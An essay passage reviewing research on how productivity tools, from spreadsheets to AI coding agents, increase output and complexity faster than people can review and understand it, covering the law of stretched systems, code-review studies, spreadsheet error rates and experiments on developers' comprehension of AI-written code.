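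Part of the trouble came from the new machines themselves, which had features such as interrupts, signals that can break into a program at unpredictable moments. Dijkstra considered this a minor cause. He thought the major one was that powerful machines made feasible what programmers had not dared to dream of a few years before, and "society's ambition to apply these machines grew in proportion". Only this growth in ambition is inducement, because it leads a company to ask for payroll, stock control and orders in a single system, while interrupts make the same payroll program harder to write.

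Dijkstra had worked through the change himself, but he gave no measure of ambition, so "in proportion" is his impression. He also predicted that better methods would soon let programmers build such systems with a few per cent of the labour and hardly any bugs. If he was right about ambition, the saving in labour would have raised it again.

### The law of stretched systems

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), David Woods, who studied people and automation at Ohio State University, extended the idea to every kind of work. He called it the law of stretched systems and credited several earlier researchers with noticing it. According to the law, every system already runs at its capacity, and people will use any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity".

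His main evidence is a passage from a history of the 1991 Gulf War by the military analysts Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify operators' tasks, but almost without exception it failed to lighten their load. Leaders used virtually every advance to ask people to "do more, do it faster and do it in more complex ways". Woods replaced the military terms with general ones and remarked that the passage could have described health care or air traffic management.

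However, war is close to an ideal case for the law. An army that uses better night sights to let its crews sleep may lose to one that uses them to attack in the dark. A hospital is under pressure from its waiting list, but it has no enemy, so its managers have more freedom to use an improvement for rest or care.

Faster work is also not always more complex. A warehouse that uses a new conveyor to send out twice as many identical boxes is no harder to understand than before. Woods thought new technology usually does add complexity, because it ties parts of an operation more closely together. In his account, skilled staff work around the resulting difficulties, which hides the problems from designers. When a workaround fails, investigators tend to blame human error. If he was right, a shortfall in oversight can grow for years while the work appears to go well.

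### A loop that feeds itself

In *Complexity, Cybernetics, and Informing Science*, a paper based on talks given in 2013, Gill proposed that complexity can grow without anyone asking for it, whereas in the law of stretched systems somebody demands more. People who find their surroundings hard to cope with build information systems, which connect them to one another and bring them news faster. This changes how they behave, which makes their surroundings more complex, and they then need more elaborate systems to cope.

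Gill, who teaches information systems at the University of South Florida, gives the example of doing taxes with the program TurboTax. The task feels easier than it did with pencil and paper, but a complete description of how Gill does it would now have to include the program, which handles many tax situations besides Gill's own. So a task can become easier and more complicated at once. The example doesn't show that making a task easier leads to further complexity, which would require evidence that tax rules grew because taxpayers had software.

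Gill argues that such a loop is bound to become unsustainable, but that depends on its strength. Suppose that every unit of complexity people learn to manage creates g new units. The total is then

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, complexity doubles and then stops growing. If g is 1.1, it grows without limit. Gill does not estimate g, and complexity has no agreed unit in which anyone could measure it.

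### The need to stay familiar

There are also limits on how fast programs can grow. Manny Lehman, who studied large commercial programs such as IBM's operating system OS/360, formulated eight laws of software evolution between 1974 and 1996. They apply to programs that are part of the world they serve, such as a bank's accounting system. Under two of them, such a program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users, and it becomes more complex unless somebody works to prevent this. Both fit the law of stretched systems, but another of Lehman's laws, conservation of familiarity, works against it. Under this law, a program can grow only as fast as its developers and users can absorb the changes, so small releases that restore stability usually follow a large one.

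Lehman also doubted that better tools would speed up software development much. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, suggested that development is hard to improve because it involves feedback at many levels. For instance, a company might gain little from a faster way of writing code if its testers can't keep up.

Israeli and Feitelson's *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* examines 810 versions of the core of the Linux operating system, released between March 1994 and August 2008. Much of what they found fits conservation of familiarity. Experimental versions usually came out days apart, so a developer who knew one could expect few surprises in the next. The developers once packed so many features into a major version that it was not ready on time. They later switched to releasing a new version every two or three months, which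 limited how much could change at once. Under this schedule, growth nearly always fell below average after a large increase.

Other findings count against the law. Successive major versions differed so much that some users stayed with the old one. Linux also grew at an increasing rate for about its first ten years, and at a roughly steady rate after that. It could do so partly because more people joined, and because much of the new code supported particular processors and devices. Any one computer uses only a small part of that code, so the program grew much faster than the amount any one developer had to know. Studies of other open-source programs support continuing change and growth more consistently than they support conservation of familiarity.

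The limit exists because people have to learn something about a program before they can add to it. A developer who has an AI agent make the change can skip that learning, so the limit may take effect only later, as it did for Storey's students when simple changes began breaking their program.

Tools may also fail if they demand too much of their users. Harrison (2025) describes this argument, made by the researchers Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson, in *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower*. In October 1935 a new Boeing bomber stalled and crashed at a US Army flying competition, killing the pilot and another crew member. A newspaper called the plane "too much airplane for one man to fly". The Army then gave pilots a checklist on an index card, and they flew the bomber, the B-17, 1.8 million miles without an accident.

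Limits on human memory therefore held the bomber back only until somebody found a simple way around them. Miton and Jackson concluded that such aids can themselves lead to more complexity, since safer flying encouraged investment in more advanced aircraft. This kind of selection also removes only tools that are hard to use, so a tool that is easy to use but hard to oversee could do very well. Harrison notes that a chatbot's simple interface widens the gap between using the technology and understanding it, a trade-off Miton considers worthwhile.

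### When writing outpaces reviewing

Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines of code a week and has just enough time to review them all. A new AI tool lets it review twice as much and write five times as much. If the team uses the tool fully, it writes 50,000 lines a week and reviews 20,000, leaving 60 per cent unreviewed. The team reviews more code than before, but Michie and Johnston's ratio of comprehension to complexity has probably fallen.

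If every thousand lines contain one fault and reviewers catch half of the faults in the code they review, five faults a week used to get through. Now ten get through in the reviewed code and thirty in the unreviewed code, eight times as many as before. To bring the number back to five, the tool would have to make only an eighth as many faults per line. The team could instead write 20,000 lines a week, review all of them, and still produce twice as much as before.

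*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the main program. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

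The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it. They set this against colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main model is

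log(y) = d + m + b·A + c·log(1 + L)

Here y is the developer's number of pull requests in a month, d is a constant for that developer, and m is a constant for that month. A is 1 if the developer was using AI and 0 otherwise, and L is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month. By April 2026 the two AI terms added up to 0.38, which corresponds to 46 per cent more pull requests. Some other methods gave smaller estimates. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once in early 2026, so the data can't show whether AI caused it.

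The number of people reviewing code did not keep up:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number they reviewed therefore more than doubled, but the number they didn't review grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Many of their reviews were also slight. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

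The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly. The author of an AI-written change was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks that followed. He and colleagues took these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no records of service failures or of how hard the code had become to maintain, and developers can only revert a mistake that somebody has noticed. The study therefore shows a loss of human review but does not show that harm resulted, and the automated reviewers may have caught much of what people missed.

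The company's managers responded to a better tool by demanding more output, as the law of stretched systems predicts. Developers did not take the time they saved as leisure. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and did 11 per cent of their work outside normal hours instead of 7. But most of them took up the main AI tool after the order to double output, so nobody can tell how much more they would have chosen to do without that order.

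It is also unclear how much complexity they added. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, but He and colleagues did not measure how its parts interacted. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older ones was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. The need to be familiar with the older code may have slowed work on it, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

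Code review can itself create demand for more AI. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have more pull requests to handle. This is one step in a loop like Gill's, in which a tool for writing code creates the need for a tool to check it.

Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

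### Much more code, slightly more software

Extra code adds to what people must oversee only if somebody uses it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced how much of it is used, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who was similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

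Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes. They worked on about 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. The separate effects of two kinds of tool show where the gain shrank:

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
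| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

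(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula's numbers were chosen to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that this would lead to 55 per cent more files, close to the actual increase of 51 per cent. Applying the formula at each later stage gives about 9 per cent more releases. Even unlimited code would increase releases by only about 9 per cent under the formula, because people have to do the rest of the work. Agents increased releases by 20 per cent, probably because they also help with the later stages.

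These results suggest that people write far more code when doing so becomes easy, even without a company-wide order like the one He and colleagues studied. The line counts exaggerate the change, since AI agents often write wordy code. The developers also chose to adopt the tools, perhaps when they were about to get busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Their commits rose by only 23 per cent in the long run, compared with 109 per cent for those who adopted the agents in the table.

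The slower growth in releases suggests that the inducement to add complexity weakens considerably before it affects the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. An incomprehensible app may do little harm if hardly anyone opens it. But each release counts once regardless of how much code it contains, so releases may have become harder to oversee without the count showing it. The study also leaves out software that companies use only internally, where a fault may do the most damage.

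Human effort is a reliable limit only while people have to take part. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began approving some pull requests automatically. This weakened the limit, although it may have been sensible for low-risk changes.

### What would refute the law

Taken literally, the law of stretched systems covers every system and every improvement, so a single clinic that buys a faster scanner and sends its staff home early would refute it. A defender could reply that the clinic was under no pressure, or that a shortage of doctors kept it from seeing more patients. If defenders can always make such a reply, no observation can count against the law. Israeli and Feitelson noticed this problem with Lehman's law of increasing complexity, where a defender can explain any fall in complexity by saying that somebody worked to reduce it.

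Woods wrote that laws of this kind "appear optional" to designers, who can ignore them but will then suffer the consequences. That makes the law of stretched systems useful advice for anyone who expects a new tool to lighten the work, but it would have to be stated more precisely to serve as a prediction.

Researchers could give an AI tool to 20 of 40 similar teams, chosen at random, and leave every team's targets and staffing alone for a year. All the teams would need a backlog of requests, so that they had more work to do if the tool saved them time. Suppose it saves each person ten hours a week. The researchers might decide beforehand that the law fails if at least five of those hours go into shorter days, more careful checking or simplifying old code. They would also have to measure both the size of the new work and how many connections it adds between parts of the program.

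Aviation counts against the strictest version of the law. Checklists and simpler displays led to more advanced aircraft, but they also made flying much safer, so only part of the improvement went into doing more. How people divide such a gain probably depends on what they are held accountable for. Airlines are accountable for crashes, whereas the engineers in He and colleagues' study had a target that counted only merged pull requests.

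## Whether people who are not programmers can check what they build

The engineers in He and colleagues' study had coworkers who could review their code, though many of the reviews were slight. Someone who builds a sales forecast in a spreadsheet usually works alone, has never learned to test a program, and may not think of the forecast as a program at all. Such people have used spreadsheets to build complicated models since the 1980s, so spreadsheets provide the longest record of whether people without training can check what they build.

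Spreadsheets are easy to start with. *The spreadsheet interface* explains that a user needs only two ideas to write formulas: a cell works as a variable, and a function relates variables to one another. If B2 holds a price and C2 a quantity, the formula =B2*C2 immediately gives the revenue. The models can then grow very large. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), Raymond Panko, who taught at the University of Hawaii, cites a survey of 72 spreadsheet builders who each picked one of their models, which had 6,000 cells on average. Panko adds that spreadsheets often allow far more complex analyses than a company could do before, so it has no earlier results to test them against. That fits the claim that tools lead users into complexity, and it is also a reason to expect oversight to fall short.

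### How often builders make mistakes

In an experiment published in 1987, Brown and Gould gave nine highly experienced spreadsheet users three word problems each and recorded their keystrokes as they built the spreadsheets. All nine made at least one mistake. Panko reports errors in 63 per cent of the 27 spreadsheets, while other accounts give 44 per cent. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that the experimenters observed 17 errors. Seventeen is 63 per cent of 27, so the higher figure may count errors instead of spreadsheets. Eleven of the errors were in formulas and only three were typing mistakes.

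Later experiments had similar results. Panko's review covers about a thousand people who built 1,170 spreadsheets, most with only 25 to 50 cells, and 51 per cent of the spreadsheets contained errors. A later tally in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) covers 14 experiments with people working alone, in which an average of 3.9 per cent of cells had errors.

Audits of spreadsheets in real use are harder to interpret. Auditors found errors in 24 per cent of the 367 spreadsheets in Panko's review, but in 91 per cent of the 54 they examined from 1997 onwards. The older audits mostly used weaker methods, and the largest counted only errors big enough to change a tax bill. Panko later calculated that, on average, 5.2 per cent of cells contained errors. Powell and colleagues point out that 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind this figure came from one study, which counted "issues"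 that auditors raised about first drafts. The average for the other 13 is about 1.3 per cent.

Even a low error rate per formula can make an error likely in a large spreadsheet. If each of n formulas independently has a probability p of being wrong, the probability that the sheet has no errors is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a sheet with 100 formulas has a 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, chance of being free of errors.

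| Error rate per formula | Error-free with 25 formulas | With 100 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 1.3% | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 3.9% | 37% | 2% | under 0.01% |

Real mistakes are not independent. Someone who misunderstands depreciation will get every depreciation formula wrong, and people write a formula once and copy it. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If the 100 formulas are ten originals, each filling ten cells, the chance of having no errors rises from 13 to 82 per cent. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) allows for copying by counting only unique formulas, and still puts the chance of at least one error at 78 to 97 per cent for all but one of the real spreadsheets it examines.

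### How confident the builders are

Brown and Gould's participants rated their confidence in their work at four out of five on average, or "quite confident". To get a clearer measure, Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 business students to build a two-year income statement and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. The 35 who worked alone put it at 18 per cent on average, but 86 per cent of them had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought their own statement was correct, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

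In another experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets. Panko warned about half of them beforehand that 80 per cent of earlier students had made mistakes on one task and 40 per cent on the other. Seven of the 28 students who were warned got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27. The warning may have helped, but a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 13 such experiments. The students also grew more confident as they worked. Panko attributes this to their finding and fixing a few mistakes, which made them feel they were good at catching them.

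The students also underestimated how the risk of error accumulates across cells. On average, they thought they had a 12.5 per cent chance of getting any one cell wrong. For the larger task, whose model solution had 42 cells, that implies a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one error, but before starting, the students without the warning put that chance at 40 per cent.

### The spreadsheet behind JPMorgan's risk figures

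*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business-school case study, recounts that the American bank's investment office exceeded its risk limit on four days in a row in January 2012. The limit applied to value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, excluding the few worst days. On 30 January the office switched to a new model, and the estimate immediately fell by about half.

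The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets that staff had to complete by hand, copying data from one to another, according to the bank's own report on the affair, which Calleam quotes. The bank used this process even though its model reviewers had noted that it was "error prone", according to the same report, quoted in ISG's *the spreadsheet and the whale* (2013). A US Senate subcommittee found that the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, was under pressure to finish quickly, and worked for the traders instead of the risk managers, according to a summary in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. He then operated the model himself, with some parts still untested.

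The bank's investigators later found that the spreadsheet miscalculated changes in rates. It subtracted the old rate from the new one, then divided the result by the sum of the two, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every change it measured this way and made the market look half as volatile. The investigators thought this had probably lowered the value at risk, but could not say by how much.

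The bank went back to the old model, and the trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. The spreadsheet's false figure removed one of the warnings, but it was only part of the cause. Traders and managers also disregarded several other risk measures and limits, and the new method might have given a lower figure even without the mistake.

The faulty calculation was short and easy to follow. Anyone could have found the mistake in minutes by trying the calculation on two numbers and comparing the answer with the intended one. The new figure was also the one the traders needed, so they had little reason to look for a mistake.

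### Tool, training or review

Disasters like this are weak evidence about ordinary spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues describe an audit of three large workbooks at an industrial firm, containing about 60,000 cells in total. The auditors found 1,832 faulty cells but classed only 241 as quantitative errors, and they found no result wrong enough to have seriously hurt the company. At the telephone company NYNEX, 45 errors in a large budgeting spreadsheet changed its results by 1.2 per cent. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) suggests that quite a few errors are too small to matter or still lead to the right decision.

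*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two professional auditors independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper", though it acknowledges that there are no hard data. The benefits of spreadsheets are just as poorly measured, but they must be large. Without a spreadsheet, a shop owner who can now compare twenty prices in an afternoon would probably guess, and a model with a small mistake is often better than a guess.

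Panko gives an error rate of 2 to 5 per cent for lines of code when programmers first write them, about the same as for spreadsheet cells, so spreadsheets do not seem to make people unusually careless. But software developers then spend about a third of their effort on testing, which leaves errors in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of lines. Spreadsheet builders rarely test systematically. They usually look over the results to see if they seem reasonable, which Panko considers an ineffective check.

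Training has limited benefits. On a deliberately simple task, 35 per cent of undergraduates' spreadsheets contained errors, compared with 24 per cent of those built by business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet-building experience at work. The experienced group had only 17 people, so the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment that Powell and colleagues describe, students who received advice on planning, simplifying formulas or testing averaged 4.2 to 4.6 errors, compared with 6.4 for those who received none.

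Working with other people makes a bigger difference. In Panko's slow-cooker experiment, 27 per cent of the groups of three made an error, compared with 86 per cent of the students working alone. Powell and colleagues cite an experiment in which individuals inspecting a spreadsheet found about a third of the errors and groups found about two-thirds. Professional software teams that go through a program line by line find around 80 per cent of its errors.

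Lack of review therefore looks like the main cause, though the tool contributes to it by letting one person finish a model alone. Companies could require a second person to check important models. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) reports that companies rarely write good practice into their procedures, and that staff largely ignore the rules where they exist.

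### Software built by describing it

Since 2025, people with no programming background have been able to build whole applications by describing them to an AI. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "vibe coding". These users judge the program mainly by running it, and when something goes wrong they usually ask the AI again instead of looking for the fault in the code.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman with a background in educational management and no software development experience. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool build the app, tested it, and got the tool to correct the bugs she found. The tool still made significant mistakes. This is a single case, but it shows that someone who knows what an app is for can find at least some of its faults without reading the code.

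In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, of whom a third had no programming background, a third were novices and a third were professionals. The non-programmers agreed more strongly than the professionals that AI let them build software they could not have built otherwise. They were also more likely to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging by hand, and to give up on a fault because they could not understand the code. About 45 per cent of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only respondents who admitted to never checking were non-programmers.

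Like the professionals, the non-programmers tended to agree that AI-written code is often fragile and can look correct while hiding deeper problems. That seems more realistic than the confidence of Panko's students, but Fawzy and colleagues asked about AI-written code in general. In the slow-cooker experiment, Panko's students were more pessimistic about other people's spreadsheets than about their own. Vibe coders may likewise believe that AI-written code is often faulty and still trust the app they built.

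The survey also relied on self-reports. Of the 96 participants whom the researchers could match to a questionnaire from four weeks earlier, 25 had put themselves in a different experience group then. Differences between the groups in checking and debugging disappeared once the analysis controlled for how much people used AI and how much code they wrote without it. People who wrote more code by themselves checked more often, which suggests that practice matters more than job title.

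Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales staff an AI's analyses of marketing data, with plain-language explanations of the code. They repeatedly told participants that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to find some. Participants still frequently missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. Dividing each analysis into clear steps and showing alternatives helped, but many participants struggled to reason through them.

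A builder who tests an app by using it can also miss some faults. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an access check written by the agent of Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions. The check let in people it should have kept out, and it went into more than 170 apps unnoticed. A teacher who builds an app for booking parents' evenings, for example, can see whether a booking appears at the right time. To find a fault like Lovable's, she would have to try to read one family's details while logged in as another, and she may not know to test this.

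Many of these programs would do little harm if they failed. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of the non-programmers used vibe coding for hobbies and 28 per cent for work. A faulty household budget mostly harms the household, but an app on the internet can expose other people's data even if its owner built it casually.

### What it is worth to be able to read the formulas

A person who writes a spreadsheet formula can read it, while the teacher cannot read her app's code. But being able to read the formulas helps people notice mistakes less than one might expect. Panko's students could read every formula and still missed most of their failures. In an experiment cited by Powell and colleagues, people searching a spreadsheet for planted errors found about half, and those who could see the formulas found no more than those who saw only the numbers.

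Being able to read the code or formulas matters more once somebody suspects a fault. At JPMorgan, investigators could open the spreadsheet, see the division by the wrong quantity and know what to change. The teacher can't read her app's code, so she has to describe the symptom to the AI, accept whatever it changes, and test the app again without knowing what else the change affected. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI. A professional could read the code for the teacher, but she would then need the expert help that the tool had seemed to make unnecessary.

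## Whether developers understand the code that AI writes for them

A trained developer can read code that the teacher with the booking app could not. But the developer who asked for refunds has two thousand lines to read. They already pass their tests, so the developer is under little pressure to read them closely. Several research groups have tested how well people in this position understand the code they accept.

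### What people mean by cognitive debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking out a loan. The team saves time at first but loses time later, when the messy code slows down every change. Cognitive debt applies the same idea to what people know. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define it as the gap between how well a person or team understands their software and how well they need to understand it for their present or future work. By this definition, developers have no cognitive debt for a part of the software they will never have to work on, even if they don't understand it.

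The term has several narrower uses. Storey uses it to mean a loss of shared understanding across a team. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, study cases where one person understands too little for a particular task. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, use "comprehension debt" for what results when developers know they don't understand some code but put off learning it because it works. Some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in people's own mental skills, which is a separate question.

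A developer may not understand code that the team as a whole still understands, as when one developer can't explain the refund code but a colleague can. A team can also lose track of its program without noticing, in which case nobody has knowingly put off understanding it. Researchers can measure one developer's understanding in an afternoon, but a team's understanding wears away over months, so most of the evidence about it comes from what developers report.

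### Looking for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three short Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each person wrote one program alone and another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. In this crossover design, researchers compare people with themselves, so differences in skill matter less. They also varied which task went with which condition.

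Once the programs passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. Participants then had to find the errors by reading the code without running it. They also searched a ready-made solution to the third task, which contained five errors. Nobody had told them beforehand that they would have to look for errors.

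| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors credited to memory of the code | 59% | 34% | – |

Participants finished about 20 per cent faster on code they had written themselves than on AI-assisted code, and found 11 per cent more errors. After allowing for task, order and experience, Oertel and colleagues estimated that people needed 22 per cent less time per error in self-written code. This difference is statistically significant but imprecise, with a plausible range from 1 to 38 per cent. The advantage of AI-assisted code over unseen code is much more certain, with people needing about half as much time per error.

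The AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the search, so the cognitive debt was small when measured in time. A developer could repeat the search twenty times before losing the time saved. But participants missed 20 per cent of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11 per cent in their own, and saving time does not make up for a missed error that reaches customers.

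Participants did not use the time they had saved to test the AI's code more thoroughly, and ten admitted in interviews that they had checked it only superficially. Their ratings of their own understanding still corresponded to how quickly they found errors. Of the 33 who gave ratings, 12 thought they understood their own program better than the one they had not seen before, 18 saw no difference and 3 thought they understood the unseen program better. One participant said that human-written code was easier to follow and cited the unseen program as an example, although an AI had also written that program.

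People who kept most of the AI chat's lines and pasted most of the task description into their prompts took significantly longer to find each error. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and people who worked this way may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

The programs were tiny, each a single method (a named block of code that does one job), and participants searched them within the same session. Much of the advantage of self-written code came from memory, which might fade after a few months. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the researchers' own ten trials of the grade task, its first attempt was wrong every time. Participants sometimes had to repair its work, which may have taught them how the code worked. A stronger model would give them less to repair, though it might also write clearer code.

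### Why other experiments give different answers

The gap was larger in an experiment with coding agents. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a five-by-five version of noughts and crosses for the web. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

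The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about their own code. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average chatbot user scored higher than about four-fifths of the agent users.

Some of this was a failure to remember. Agent users were worse at recognising which elements their code contained and which version they had submitted, both of which a working developer can look up. They were also worse at explaining what a snippet was for. They were not reliably worse at predicting how the site would behave if a snippet changed, and those questions come closest to testing what a developer needs to know before altering a program.

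The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others because they started from better code. But among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written their own did better.

Shen and Tamkin found a different kind of loss in an earlier experiment, which Oertel and colleagues summarise. In the experiment, 52 developers worked with an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had the AI write the code. The quiz tested knowledge that developers could use in other projects, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked about a single program.

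Two smaller studies found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. Each student added one feature without AI, then a similar one with the assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the task in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They answered 48 per cent of questions about the application correctly after using Copilot and 52 per cent after working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone used Copilot second, after spending up to half an hour on the same application. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden some loss of understanding.

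The other small study, by Alakmeh and colleagues, had 21 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had the AI, and struggled to answer questions about their work and to apply it to a new task.

The studies disagree partly because of sample size. With 15 participants, whose scores typically varied by about three points out of 15, Qiao and colleagues could easily have missed a loss of ten percentage points. The studies also tested knowledge of different things. Oertel, Balepur and their colleagues asked about the program participants had just worked on, which gives a large advantage to people who wrote it by hand. Qiao and colleagues asked about a whole application, most of which the students had not written in either condition. And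 because Balepur and colleagues designed their chatbot to make students write, they compared writing code with delegating it, rather than working with and without AI.

People's habits may matter as much as the tool. In the Copilot half of Qiao and colleagues' study, students who understood more looked back at code they had written or inserted 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. In Balepur and colleagues' study, seven agent users who approved changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for six who let changes through automatically. Even the seven scored below the chatbot users' average. The seven knew more web programming beforehand than the six, and they had not been assigned to review changes this way, so better programmers may check more.

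### What developers report from their jobs

Many of the programs developers work on in their jobs are too long to read in one sitting. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations, 18 of whom also used agents in their daily work. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000 and that "People have started to give up" on reading them. Another described a backlog of pull requests because colleagues produced work quickly but did not review it all. Duplicated and unused code could also make a program hard to follow. One developer found the same thousand lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used.

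Some of the developers knowingly put off understanding the code. One said there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code that might eventually explode, but felt they had to keep going. When such code fails, some developers ask the AI to fix it, then rerun the existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build agents, 54 per cent rated this practice effective, the lowest share for any of the study's twelve recommended practices. The practice resembles what the teacher does with her app, except that the developers have tests and could read the code if they had to. Each repair may also add more code that nobody has read.

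*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Ninety-three per cent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand, and 99 per cent had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a single instance was enough to count and nearly every developer has also written a subtle bug by hand. A more worrying result is that only a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. The share was between 10 and 13 per cent among people with less than eight years' programming experience, and about half among the rest.

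The same researchers also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. This tested what the developers could do, but there was no comparison group. Those who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Job title and experience did not predict who would succeed.

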